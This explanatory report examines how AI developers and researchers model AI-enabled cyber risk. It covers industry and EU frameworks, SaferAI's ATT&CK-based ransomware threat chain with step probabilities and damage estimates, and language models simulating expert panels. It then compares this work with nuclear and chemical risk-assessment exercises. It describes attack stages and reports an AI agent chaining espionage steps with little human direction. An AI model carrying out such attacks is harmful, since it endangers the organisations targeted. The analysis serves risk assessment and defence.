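The leading AI companies share guidance on threat modelling through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) tells companies to write out the steps of a cyberattack, drawing on established lists such as the kill chain. They should state which attackers, tools and skills they assume, start from the most severe outcomes, and look for the bottlenecks where AI would help most. The report also suggests linking each threat to particular tests. The Forum's web version of the report is less firm about writing out the steps, which it describes as something companies "often" do.

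The guidance standardises the language of threat models and much of the procedure. It also records a rough consensus on two warning signs: AI that enables people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, and AI that can carry out a whole attack without human help. Developers still decide how much uplift is "significant", which the Frontier Model Forum admits makes companies hard to compare. Of the six companies' cyber thresholds it lists, only Amazon's gives a baseline for uplift, which is other publicly available research or tools. An earlier Forum report describes both fixed historical standards and marginal-risk assessments as approaches developers use.

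Focusing on unskilled attackers is a choice of scope, and it affects the result. The Forum notes that company frameworks generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, even though such attackers could do the most harm. In the worm study, the experts attributed most of the baseline risk to the leading cyber states. Those states may gain less from AI because they already have the skills, but a threshold that measures only how much AI helps novices cannot show whether they do.

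The Forum also leaves open how to compare a little help for many novices with a lot of help for one attacker. In the general formula for a threat chain, both count towards the same total. A threshold for a single user's uplift would miss the effect of many people each gaining a little.

### The European code

Developers can use the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Measure 4.1 of the code requires signatories to set clear, measurable thresholds of acceptable risk for each systemic risk they identify. They must base these thresholds on evidence that includes tests, risk modelling, numerical estimates and monitoring after release, and explain how they use the thresholds to decide whether to accept a risk.

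Risk modelling thus becomes part of a developer's justification for releasing a model. The measure standardises the kinds of evidence and the duty to explain, but it lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable and does not prescribe a common list of attack steps.

The choice of baseline is only partly settled. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues read the code as allowing comparisons with open models when a developer decides how well to protect its model from theft. They found it less clear whether a developer may also point to competitors when choosing safeguards against misuse.

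### The companies' own frameworks

By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues found that at least six of the frameworks considered competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. The table shows how five of them defined the comparison in their 2025 versions.

| Company | Comparison | What the company must decide |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tools of 2021, for biological and chemical threats | How much help is "meaningful" |
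| Google DeepMind | Public models with weaker security, when setting protection against theft | Whether its own model is meaningfully more capable |
| Meta | A world without this particular model | Whether the attack would still occur |
| Microsoft | Current tools and information, including open-weight models | How much extra capability matters |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Whether other AI models count as tools |

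Meta's test is the narrowest. A model crosses the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without it. If two companies released equivalent models, neither would cross this threshold, even if the scenario required at least one of them.

OpenAI's fixed baseline had an exception based on what competitors did. If another developer released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own, but only after confirming the release and concluding that the overall risk would not meaningfully increase. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions limit a race to the bottom but don't prevent a slower decline, because OpenAI could keep lowering its safeguards as competitors lowered theirs and still be more protective than they were.

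Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed a similar exception only in an "extreme emergency". Its 2024 revision extended this to cases where a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and its actions posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors and a chapter on regular Risk Reports. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, these reports should appear every three to six months and describe the overall risk even when Anthropic's models add little to it.

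Reporting the overall risk addresses the problem of accumulation by showing readers a total that a series of small increments would hide. But GovAI points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. GovAI also worries that other developers will use the new policy as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

New laws have added definitions of harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers "catastrophic" risks as defined by Californian law and "systemic" risks under the European code. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The company was preparing a new version of that framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). A baseline stays fixed only until the developer revises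 the document, and *Silent Revision* (2026) examines changes to safety frameworks that developers did not disclose.

Some thresholds don't require a baseline. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which means that, with suitable tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Analysts can agree that a model has this ability even if they disagree about the right baseline. To say how much risk it adds, they would still need a baseline, the number of attackers and the state of the defences.

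The choice of baseline matters most for open-weight developers because they cannot withdraw a model after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with a baseline, much as Kapoor and colleagues found two years earlier. It recommends the most intensive checks for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones and lighter checks for those well below them. An assessor who considered GLM-5.3 well below the best closed models because it was several months behind them would have applied the lighter checks, but the model later produced working attacks on Firefox.

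## Nine cyberattack models built on standard steps

Developers following industry guidance or the European code have to model threats, but they choose the steps and the numbers themselves. SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, has tried to standardise more of the process. In December 2025 its researchers published a general method and applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack, taking the nuclear industry's shift to numerical safety assessment as their precedent.

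### Six stages and a catalogue of tactics

Murray and colleagues set out the method in six stages:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the main risks.
2. Build a model of each one from the number of actors, the attempts each makes, the steps of the attack and the harm per success.
3. Estimate every factor at the baseline.
4. Choose indicators of what AI can do, such as scores on benchmarks (standard tests).
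5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had AI with a given score.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation.

The nine scenarios range from amateurs who trick small companies into paying fake invoices to a state unit that steals aerospace secrets. The researchers left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make a negligible difference, so finding that AI raises the risk in most of the nine would be weak evidence about cyberattacks in general.

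SaferAI took its steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that the American nonprofit MITRE maintains. The version it used has 14 tactics, which are aims such as gaining "initial access" to a network, and lists techniques for achieving each. ATT&CK is more detailed than the seven-phase kill chain and covers both simple and complex attacks.

But ATT&CK is a catalogue of tactics, which attackers can reorder, repeat or skip. To build a chain of steps from it, SaferAI's researchers kept a tactic only if failure at it would end the attack, and asked for one probability to cover every use of it. They also tried to avoid counting the same obstacle twice. In their ransomware models, for example, "defence evasion" has no step of its own because the other steps already allow for the risk of detection. A second team could also take its steps from ATT&CK but give defence evasion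 a separate probability of 0.5. If it left the other numbers unchanged, its risk estimate would be half of SaferAI's.

### From ten gangs to $102 million a year

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* works through one baseline in full, in which a criminal group of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees, steals its data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom. The group is an "affiliate", meaning it uses ransomware supplied by a larger criminal operation.

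*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimates the number of such groups by starting from about 700 affiliates worldwide and assuming that 200 of them are groups of this size. Of those, 40 per cent attack companies of the right size, 40 per cent of these both steal and encrypt data, and 29 per cent of these get in through a software flaw. That leaves nine groups, which the researchers rounded to ten, with a 90 per cent range from 1 to 40.

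They had three estimates of how many attempts a group makes in a year: 150 from the working time available, 350 from records of successful attacks, and 400 from the income a group would need to stay together. They chose 200. The table shows their probabilities for the steps and two columns calculated from those probabilities.

| Step | Chance of success | Attempts stopped, out of 100 | Gain if the step always succeeded |
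|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access: entering the network | 60% | 40.0 | 1.67-fold |
| Execution: running malicious code | 50% | 30.0 | 2-fold |
| Privilege escalation: gaining administrator rights | 70% | 9.0 | 1.43-fold |
| Discovery: locating important systems and data | 85% | 3.2 | 1.18-fold |
| Lateral movement: reaching other machines | 65% | 6.2 | 1.54-fold |
| Collection: gathering the data | 90% | 1.2 | 1.11-fold |
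| Command and control: staying in contact with the malicious code | 90% | 1.0 | 1.11-fold |
| Exfiltration: copying the data out | 85% | 1.4 | 1.18-fold |
| Impact: encrypting the files | 80% | 1.6 | 1.25-fold |

The product is 6.4 per cent. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, made up of $650,000 for recovery and an average ransom of $165,000 (30 per cent of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000). The expected yearly damage is therefore

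10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

Initial access stops the most attempts, 40 in every 100. But attackers would gain more from help with execution, which stops fewer attempts only because fewer reach it. No single step dominates, since even AI that made execution certain would only double the damage if nothing else changed.

SaferAI checked the result against ransom payments. Scaled up to all affiliates, the model implies about $600 million a year, compared with a recorded total of $813 million for 2024. This comparison supports the product of the model's factors but not the value of each one. If groups made twice as many attempts and each was half as likely to succeed, the total would be the same, but AI could then multiply the chance of success by up to twice as much.

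The estimate of 350 attempts depends on what counts as an affiliate. LockBit, once the largest ransomware operation, had about 190 affiliates and 2,500 victims over four years, or roughly three per affiliate per year. SaferAI treated an affiliate as a whole group when it counted actors but as one person when it used these figures to estimate attempts. If LockBit's affiliates were groups, the estimate would be about 35 attempts per group instead of 350. An agreed catalogue of steps does not prevent this kind of difference, because the difference arises outside the steps.

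### Turning test scores into capabilities

SaferAI chose two benchmarks to measure what AI adds. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The researchers assigned one benchmark to each factor, even where neither fitted well. For example, the experts had to estimate the size of ransoms from an AI system's performance on Cybench, although SaferAI concedes that ransoms probably have little to do with either benchmark. One expert may see no connection, while another may take a high score as a sign of general ability. Running the benchmark again would not settle this evidence difference.

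Translating a score into a level of capability requires another choice. The experts had to imagine an AI system that can solve every task up to a given difficulty, but real systems fail some easy tasks and solve some hard ones. An OpenAI system had solved five BountyBench tasks, which SaferAI ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. The researchers added these ranks to get 113, and treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, whose ranks add up to 105. Counting solved tasks would have placed it at level 5, and using the hardest task solved would have placed it at level 41.

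The mapping also has an upper limit, because a system that solves every task receives the same risk estimate as any more capable system.

### What nine experts disagreed about

SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts to a Delphi study of the ransomware scenario, and nine accepted. Each answered 50 questions, covering ten factors at five levels of AI capability. For every question they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by superforecasters and answered again.

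The researchers did not ask about the four steps that already had at least an 85 per cent chance of success. Making all four certain to succeed would multiply the attack's overall chance of success by 1.7, so leaving them out could miss only a moderate uplift.

Estimates of quantities (actors, attempts and damage) varied far more than estimates of probabilities. The variation in quantity estimates also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, while the variation in probability estimates stayed about the same.

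The contrast is partly arithmetic, because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent but the number of new gangs has no such limit. Small differences in probabilities can also multiply into a large difference in the total. If one expert gave 0.9 for each of five steps and another gave 0.7, the first expert's product would be about 3.5 times the second's.

The workshop experts also had substantive disagreements. Some thought that AI could not remove the main barrier to entry, because ransomware operations demand deposits from new affiliates and victims take only well-known groups seriously. Others expected new groups to work outside those operations. AI could automate much of the slow technical work, allowing more attacks, but a group might hold back to avoid attracting the police. The experts also doubted whether an AI system that was good at hacking would be any better at negotiating a ransom.

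Some experts seem to have found the questions hard to follow. One gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI on one factor. The experts also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from the group's average should usually give a wide range, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

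### Experts simulated by language models

A study like this takes weeks or months, so SaferAI ran only one. For the other eight scenarios, it used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five experts, such as a malware analyst and an intelligence analyst. A human expert then checked the estimates for implausible values.

The researchers tested these simulated experts on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human estimates on average and never more than 15 per cent away, but their quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. As a result, the human estimates implied a much larger rise in total risk, in places by more than a factor of ten, even though the two groups agreed closely on the probabilities of the steps.

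*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) repeated the exercise with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Fritz had also worked on SaferAI's report. The models' probability estimates again followed the human medians, but their estimates of the numbers of actors and attempts did not. This time, Opus 4.1's uplift estimates were higher than the human experts' at high levels of capability, so simulated experts do not always err on the low side.

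Five simulated experts also provide less variety than five people. Lorenz and Fritz found that when one language model played different characters, their answers differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, and by only 0.5 after they saw a summary of one another's answers. When different models played the same character, the answers still differed by 4.4 points. Most of the variety came from the choice of model, and SaferAI used only one.

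These limits apply to SaferAI's main result, that AI systems of late 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs, where the simulated experts expected AI to help research the targets and write personalised messages. Ransomware groups gained noticeably against small companies but little against large ones.

In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated risk fell. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives a second, statistical reason. Suppose the most likely number of groups at the baseline is 10, but it could be as high as 40, so the mean is 15. An estimator who answers "11, give or take 3" for the AI scenario has raised the most likely value but lowered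 the mean, so the risk appears to fall. The simulated experts often gave ranges that were too narrow in this way, which could also have reduced the estimated uplift in the other seven scenarios.

The spread of the results is much wider than the effect of better AI. For ransomware against small companies, the simulated experts' most likely total was $103 million a year with the AI of late 2025, and the 90 per cent range ran from $9 million to $1.7 billion. With AI that solves every benchmark task, the most likely total was $196 million. SaferAI advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

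### Asking for parts or for totals

SaferAI hopes that detailed numbers will let experts pinpoint where they disagree. Critics of the method would rather show experts everything known about an AI system and ask directly how much damage it will cause. Experts who agree on every narrow question but would give different totals must disagree about how the parts fit together. If a study collects only their estimates of the parts and multiplies them in a way the organisers chose, it will miss that disagreement and make it look as if the experts had endorsed the organisers' structure.

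The critics also object that SaferAI's models leave out feedback. For a given benchmark score, the models treat the number of actors, the attempts, the chance of success and the damage as independent, so they don't account for profitable attacks attracting more criminals. They also hold defences constant, although mounting losses should lead companies to spend more on defence. The easiest victims may also run out. An expert who estimates the total can allow for all these effects, at least roughly.

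Defenders of narrow questions reply that experts who give different totals may have different attacks in mind. One may picture a small gang and another a state, and their totals do not show this. When everyone answers the same precise question, more of the remaining variation reflects real disagreement. Separate answers also show where the risk comes from, and a company needs to know that to decide which defence to strengthen.

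In Lorenz and Fritz's work, four of the five simulated experts on each panel misread SaferAI's question about ransoms. The question listed both the share of victims who pay and the average payment among those who do. It intended the experts to start from the average, $550,000, but these four multiplied it by the share and started from $165,000, which is lower by a factor of 3.3. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6 per cent of the human median at every level. Narrow questions can still be misread, but they made this misreading easy to find. In a direct estimate of yearly damage, it would have been one of many possible causes of a gap between estimates.

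The critics are right about structure, and the defence does not address that objection. Better wording can remove misunderstandings about a step, but it cannot reveal that an expert rejects the sequence of steps. The objection about feedback is less decisive, because nobody has shown that experts who estimate a total account for feedback correctly. Modellers could also add the missing links, but each would need its own estimate, and there may be no data for it.

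SaferAI's study does not compare the two approaches using the same experts and the same scenario. To do so, half of the experts could estimate the yearly damage first and the steps afterwards, while the other half did the reverse. If an expert's steps multiplied to $100 million but their direct estimate was $1 billion, the organisers could ask which figure the expert would change, and why. The answer would show whether a step was mistaken or missing. GovAI's worm study collected both kinds of estimate, but the researchers fixed the damage parameter themselves, so the two were not fully comparable. To learn which approach is more accurate, researchers would also have to compare the estimates with losses recorded later.

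### Whether other analyses find the same bottlenecks

Other teams have used standard steps to measure different things, and their results do not point to one common bottleneck. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, measures how much AI reduces the cost of an attack's bottlenecks. It counts a step as a bottleneck if the step takes at least 10 per cent of the resources the attack needs. According to Murray and colleagues, the framework follows the kill chain and draws on more than 12,000 real incidents in which attackers used AI.

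The step that takes attackers the most time may not be the one most likely to fail. SaferAI gives reconnaissance, in which attackers look for suitable victims, a 100 per cent chance of success, so this step cannot lower the estimated chance that a ransomware attack succeeds. But SaferAI also lists selecting victims among the most time-consuming tasks in the same model. If a task took 60 per cent of a group's time and AI did it instantly, the group could make 2.5 times as many attempts. In SaferAI's model, that gain would raise the number of attempts but not the probability of success at any step.

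Some companies have used cost or productivity in their own thresholds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI company Magic set its threshold at a tenfold fall in an expert's cost of carrying out certain attacks. A draft of OpenAI's framework proposed a doubling of attackers' productivity on key tasks, but the company later removed that threshold.

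Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, diagrams that record how the probability of each factor depends on others and that analysts can update as evidence arrives. SaferAI's models are simple networks of this kind. A richer network could link profits to the number of attackers, which would meet part of the critics' objection. In their phishing example, Jackson and colleagues discuss more realistic messages, better targeting, automated infrastructure and greater volume as effects of AI, much as SaferAI's simulated experts did for its phishing scenario. However, the ransomware attack above begins with a software flaw instead of a deceptive message, so its bottlenecks may differ from those of phishing.

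Records of misuse provide a third kind of evidence. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) matched the activity of 832 accounts to ATT&CK. Anthropic had banned the accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The most common uses of AI came early in an attack or served to conceal it. 84 per cent of the account holders used AI for defence evasion and 69 per cent to develop malicious software or other tools, but only 6.5 per cent used it for lateral movement.

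These shares describe what people asked AI to do, not where their attacks failed. Few people asked for help with lateral movement, perhaps because they didn't need it, the model was poor at it, or they never got that far. In SaferAI's baseline, only 18 attempts in 100 reach that step, so requests for help with it would be rare even if AI were equally useful at every step. Guru and colleagues' data also leave out accounts with too little detail to classify, attackers who escaped notice, and attackers who used other companies' models.

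It is hard to use either study to confirm the other, even though both use ATT&CK. SaferAI's ransomware chain has no separate step for defence evasion, and it sets the probability of success for tool preparation at 100 per cent. These are the two most common uses of AI in Anthropic's records, so the chain has no probability for either that AI could raise. Any benefit from AI has to appear as more attempts or as a higher chance of success at execution and other steps.

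Lateral movement looks more important when Guru and colleagues rate how dangerous each user was. They scored every account from 0 to 100 based on the threat the person posed, the help the model gave and the actual or possible consequences. The 54 people who used AI for lateral movement averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for everyone, and no other activity was as strong a sign of a high score. The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher also rose from 33 to 56 per cent between the first and second halves of the year, though better detection may explain some of that. Dangerous attackers may be the ones who reach lateral movement with or without AI, so a high score doesn't measure uplift at that step.

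The highest score, 100, went to a group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic had disclosed in November 2025. The group used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk users, but it stood out because an AI agent linked the stages of the attack and decided what to do next with little human direction. ATT&CK has no category for this, and Guru and colleagues argue that it needs one. The same gap affects any model that treats each tactic separately. An agent that moves between steps without waiting for a person could let a group attack many more targets, even if the chance of success at every step stayed the same. SaferAI's models could represent this only as more attempts per actor, a factor that was not the largest source of change in any of the nine scenarios.

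## Reactors and chemical plants: several teams assess one installation

SaferAI took nuclear safety assessment as its precedent. Nuclear and chemical engineers have used standard methods to assess risk for decades, and in Europe separate teams have assessed the same installation. Those exercises are the closest available test of whether breaking a risk into the same steps makes estimates converge.

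### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, was starting a study of reactor accidents. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Saul Levine of the commission's staff directed it. The final report, WASH-1400, came out in October 1975 under a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

Rasmussen's team combined event trees with fault trees. An event tree starts from an initial failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system, which either works or fails. Every path through the tree is a possible accident. To estimate the probability at a branch, the team drew a fault tree that traced the safety system's failure back to pumps, valves and human errors. The team then multiplied the probabilities along a path to get the probability of that accident, as in a threat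 chain.

There were almost no recorded meltdowns to check the totals against, but the NRC still announced that someone living near a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident.

After complaints from a senior congressman, the NRC asked seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound but could not tell whether the estimated probability of a core meltdown was too high or too low. They were certain only that Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainty.

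They found errors in both directions. The team had not accounted for plant staff improvising during an accident, which made the estimates too high. It had also handled common-cause failures poorly, in which one event, such as a fire, disables several systems at once. Suppose that each of two backup systems fails one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, both systems fail one time in 10,000. If a tenth of each system's failures come from a cause that disables both, the probability is about 11 times as high. Lewis and colleagues also doubted that fires and earthquakes contributed as little as the team believed, and pointed out that such trees can never be mathematically complete.

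Industry reviewers disagreed about the direction of the error. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which draws on earlier critiques for the Electric Power Research Institute, concludes that the figures are most likely too high and that any underestimate is less than a factor of four.

The NRC accepted the Lewis review. In January 1979, its chairman told Congress that the NRC had withdrawn any endorsement of the study's executive summary, which had played down the uncertainties, and no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC kept the study's method and supported its wider use. Staff could still use it to compare accident sequences or rival designs, but could not estimate absolute probabilities of failure without adequate data.

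About two months later, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. *The Reactor Safety Study*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's short history of WASH-1400, says the accident restored the report's reputation. Rasmussen's team had identified small losses of coolant and operator error as important contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and both occurred in the accident. Lewis and colleagues had complained six months before the accident that the NRC was neglecting these findings.

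The accident therefore supported the team's account of which failures mattered, but it provided little evidence about the probabilities. When one accident has been observed, the 95 per cent interval for the expected number runs from 0.025 to 5.6, a range of more than 200-fold.

### What separate teams found

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre organised a series of exercises on reactors in the 1980s. Poucet (1991), in *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development*, lists four, which covered system reliability, common-cause failures, human reliability and sequences of events. *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987) describes the exercise on common-cause failures, in which ten teams all studied the backup water supply of the Grohnde reactor in Germany. Poucet (1988), in *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability*,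 reports that 15 teams from 11 countries joined the exercise on human reliability.

In the first exercise, each team gave an error range for its own estimate, and these ranges were much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. This matters for any model that reports a range, because one team's stated uncertainty is a poor guide to how far another team's estimate might be from its own.

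The most detailed published comparison comes from ASSURANCE, a project that ran from 1998 to 2001. Seven teams from regulators, research institutes, a university and a consultancy assessed the same ammonia store at a chemical plant, including its tanks, pipelines and the loading arms that connect it to ships and trucks. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) report the results in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*. The project followed an earlier European exercise that Amendola and colleagues described in 1992.

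Six of the teams estimated the frequency of each accident on a shared list. Their highest and lowest estimates differed by up to four orders of magnitude. The organisers then gave all the teams the same values for some facts about the plant, such as the length of each pipe, the hours it was in use and the number of deliveries. The teams recalculated, each keeping its own models and sources of failure data. The table covers the nine accidents for which the organisers set such values.

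| Accident | Highest estimate divided by lowest, first round | With common facts |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| 20-inch pipe breaks | 100 | 15 |
| 8-inch feed pipe breaks | 42 | 26 |
| 4-inch pipe to the factory breaks | 12 | 19 |
| Ship's loading arm fails | 1,400 | 620 |
| Truck's loading arm fails | 25,000 | 14,000 |
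| Pressurised tank ruptures | 26 | 33 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

The median spread fell from a factor of about 150 to 33. Most of the improvement came from the pipes, where the teams had not been assessing the same thing. For the feed pipe, one team had counted 50 metres and another 966, which accounts for the whole 19-fold gap between their estimates. This difference in scope disappeared once both teams used 10 metres.

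The exercise itself caused some of the first-round spread. The teams had visited the plant only once, had limited contact with its staff and had received loosely worded definitions of the accidents. In ordinary practice, assessors would already know basic facts such as the length of the pipe, so giving them common facts would probably narrow the spread less than the table suggests.

Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread as one to two orders of magnitude, except for the truck's loading arm. Their figures also show larger gaps for the ship's loading arm and the truck's tank. The gap for the truck's tank grew because one team raised its estimate about 600-fold when it recalculated, moving this accident from the least likely on its list to the fourth most likely.

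The truck's loading arm is a clear example of a difference in structure. Five teams expected it to fail less than once in 160,000 years. The sixth expected a failure about every 480 years, because it had divided the accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves while connected, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. Failure records existed only for the first cause. The team had to guess how often the other three occur, and those guesses made up most of its total. Without that team, the highest and lowest estimates would have differed by a factor of 40 instead of 14,000.

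A shared fault tree could have removed this difference, but shared facts about the plant could not. The teams could have added the three extra causes to every model or deleted them from the one that included them. Either choice would have brought the estimates closer together, but at very different levels of risk.

The teams also disagreed about the consequences of an accident. Some took "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that the entire contents escaped at once, others that the surrounding concrete wall held the liquid, and one that part of the roof broke. For a ruptured ship's tank, the teams' estimates of the distance at which the cloud would still kill 1 per cent of people ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. The science was unsettled in this case, with the teams estimating that between 8 and 60 per cent of the spilled ammonia would evaporate from the water.

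These differences would affect decisions. To keep homes out of the area where the yearly risk of death exceeds one in 100,000, a planner would draw a boundary with an average radius of 125 metres using one team's results and 1,310 metres using another's.

### Agreement and accuracy

After the recalculation, three teams gave the same frequency for a break in the feed pipe, 9 in 10 million per year. This is the product of the pipe's length (10 metres), a standard rate of one failure per 10 million metre-years, and the share of time the pipe is in use (91 per cent). Their agreement is no evidence that the standard rate is right for this pipe, because teams that apply the same rate to the same length would agree even if the rate were ten times too low.

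The plant's own history could not settle the question either, because at that frequency the pipe would break about once in 1.1 million years. Engineers can test such a rate only by pooling records from many similar pipes, and they have to judge which pipes are similar. For this reason, ASSURANCE teams sometimes took different numbers from the same data source.

The outlying estimate for the truck's loading arm raises the opposite problem. Lauridsen and colleagues call it "exceptionally pessimistic", and the team may have guessed badly. But trucks do sometimes move while connected, and a model that omits this cause gives it a probability of zero. If the other five teams had left out a real cause of failure, the outlying estimate would be closer to the truth, and discarding it would make the group's estimates less accurate even though they would agree more closely.

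The six teams agreed more on which accidents were likelier than on how frequent each would be. In the first round they all ranked a ruptured truck tank as the least likely. This fits the NRC's 1979 decision to allow comparisons of accidents while distrusting absolute figures. An error that affects every accident equally, such as a failure rate that is too high throughout, does not change their ranking.

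The seventh team ranked accidents by how many independent failures each required, without estimating probabilities. It placed accidents involving the truck's tank among the most likely and those involving the ship's loading arm among the least likely, almost the reverse of the other teams' order. Lauridsen and colleagues blame the method, which treats a strong barrier and a weak one as equal. A list of attack steps without probabilities has the same limitation if an analyst uses it to judge which attack is more likely.

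### Attackers who respond to defences

Chemical and nuclear engineers can at least count past failures. The ASSURANCE teams drew on surveys of defects in pressure vessels and on more than two decades of gas-pipeline incidents. Pipes of one type also tend to fail for much the same reasons from year to year. People who plan attacks, however, look for the weakest point in the defences, and they might get help from AI systems, which change within months.

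In 2006, the US government applied the engineering method to bioterrorism, using the 17-stage model in which experts estimated the probability of each of the attackers' choices. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), from a committee of the US National Academies, found mathematical mistakes, models more detailed than the data could support and a more basic problem with how the assessors had treated terrorists. The committee argued that the probability of an attacker's choice should be derived from an analysis of the attacker's goals and knowledge, not estimated by experts. In a draft, it advised the government not to use the assessment at all.

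The Department of Homeland Security (DHS 2008) rejected much of this, replying that intelligence analysts already considered terrorists' reasoning when they gave their probabilities. It also objected to the committee's alternative, a model in which attackers choose whatever does the most damage, arguing that attackers cannot reliably predict the damage from a biological weapon. DHS admitted that even the US government could not always predict it. A simpler method that DHS ran in parallel confirmed 75 to 80 per cent of its priorities, but two methods that share assumptions can agree and both be wrong.

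Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, gave a fuller defence. Bennett had managed the government's assessment. They proposed estimating probabilities for a stated baseline of defences, motives and capabilities, and re-estimating them whenever defences changed. They also argued that avoiding numbers conceals disagreement. In 1951, US intelligence officials agreed to describe a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". When one of them later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

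Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, answered that the problem is that the attacker knows things the defender does not. Brown had served on the National Academies committee. In one example, an attacker can attempt only one of two plans. Everyone agrees that plan A has a 30 per cent chance of success and plan B 60 per cent, and that either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an unprepared target. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or lightly for both, which cuts each death toll to 200,000.

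An analyst using conventional methods predicts that the attacker will choose plan B and recommends preparing heavily for it. But the attacker may investigate the plans before choosing. The expected deaths in this table follow from Brown and Cox's figures.

| What the attacker can find out first | Prepare heavily for B | Prepare lightly for both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
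| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the second row, the attacker switches to A whenever B turns out to be unworkable. In the third, the attacker also prefers A if both would work, and gives up if neither would. The agreed probabilities of 30 and 60 per cent are the same in every row, yet the better defence changes. Analysts could therefore agree on every step and number in this example and still choose the wrong defence.

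A second example uses invented records of 2,111 attacks. Type A attacks succeeded 46 per cent of the time and type B attacks 11 per cent, so a defender would try to prevent type A. But the attackers know that they have elite and ordinary members. Elite members mostly used A, and succeeded half the time with it and 91 per cent of the time with B. Ordinary members mostly used B, and succeeded 10 per cent of the time with it and 5 per cent with A. Type B is easier for both groups. If better defences against A drove everyone to B, the overall success rate would rise from 29 to 49 per cent.

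Ezell and another colleague objected that such toy examples prove little about real assessments, and repeated that analysts take terrorists' knowledge into account. In a rejoinder, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox pointed out that nobody can take into account knowledge they do not have, and that one counterexample can refute a general claim.

They are right that the standard formula can lead to the wrong choice of defence, but the examples do not show how often this happens or how much harm results. The proposal to re-estimate probabilities after each change in defences answers part of the objection, because it accounts for attackers who respond to what they can see, but not for what attackers learn in secret.

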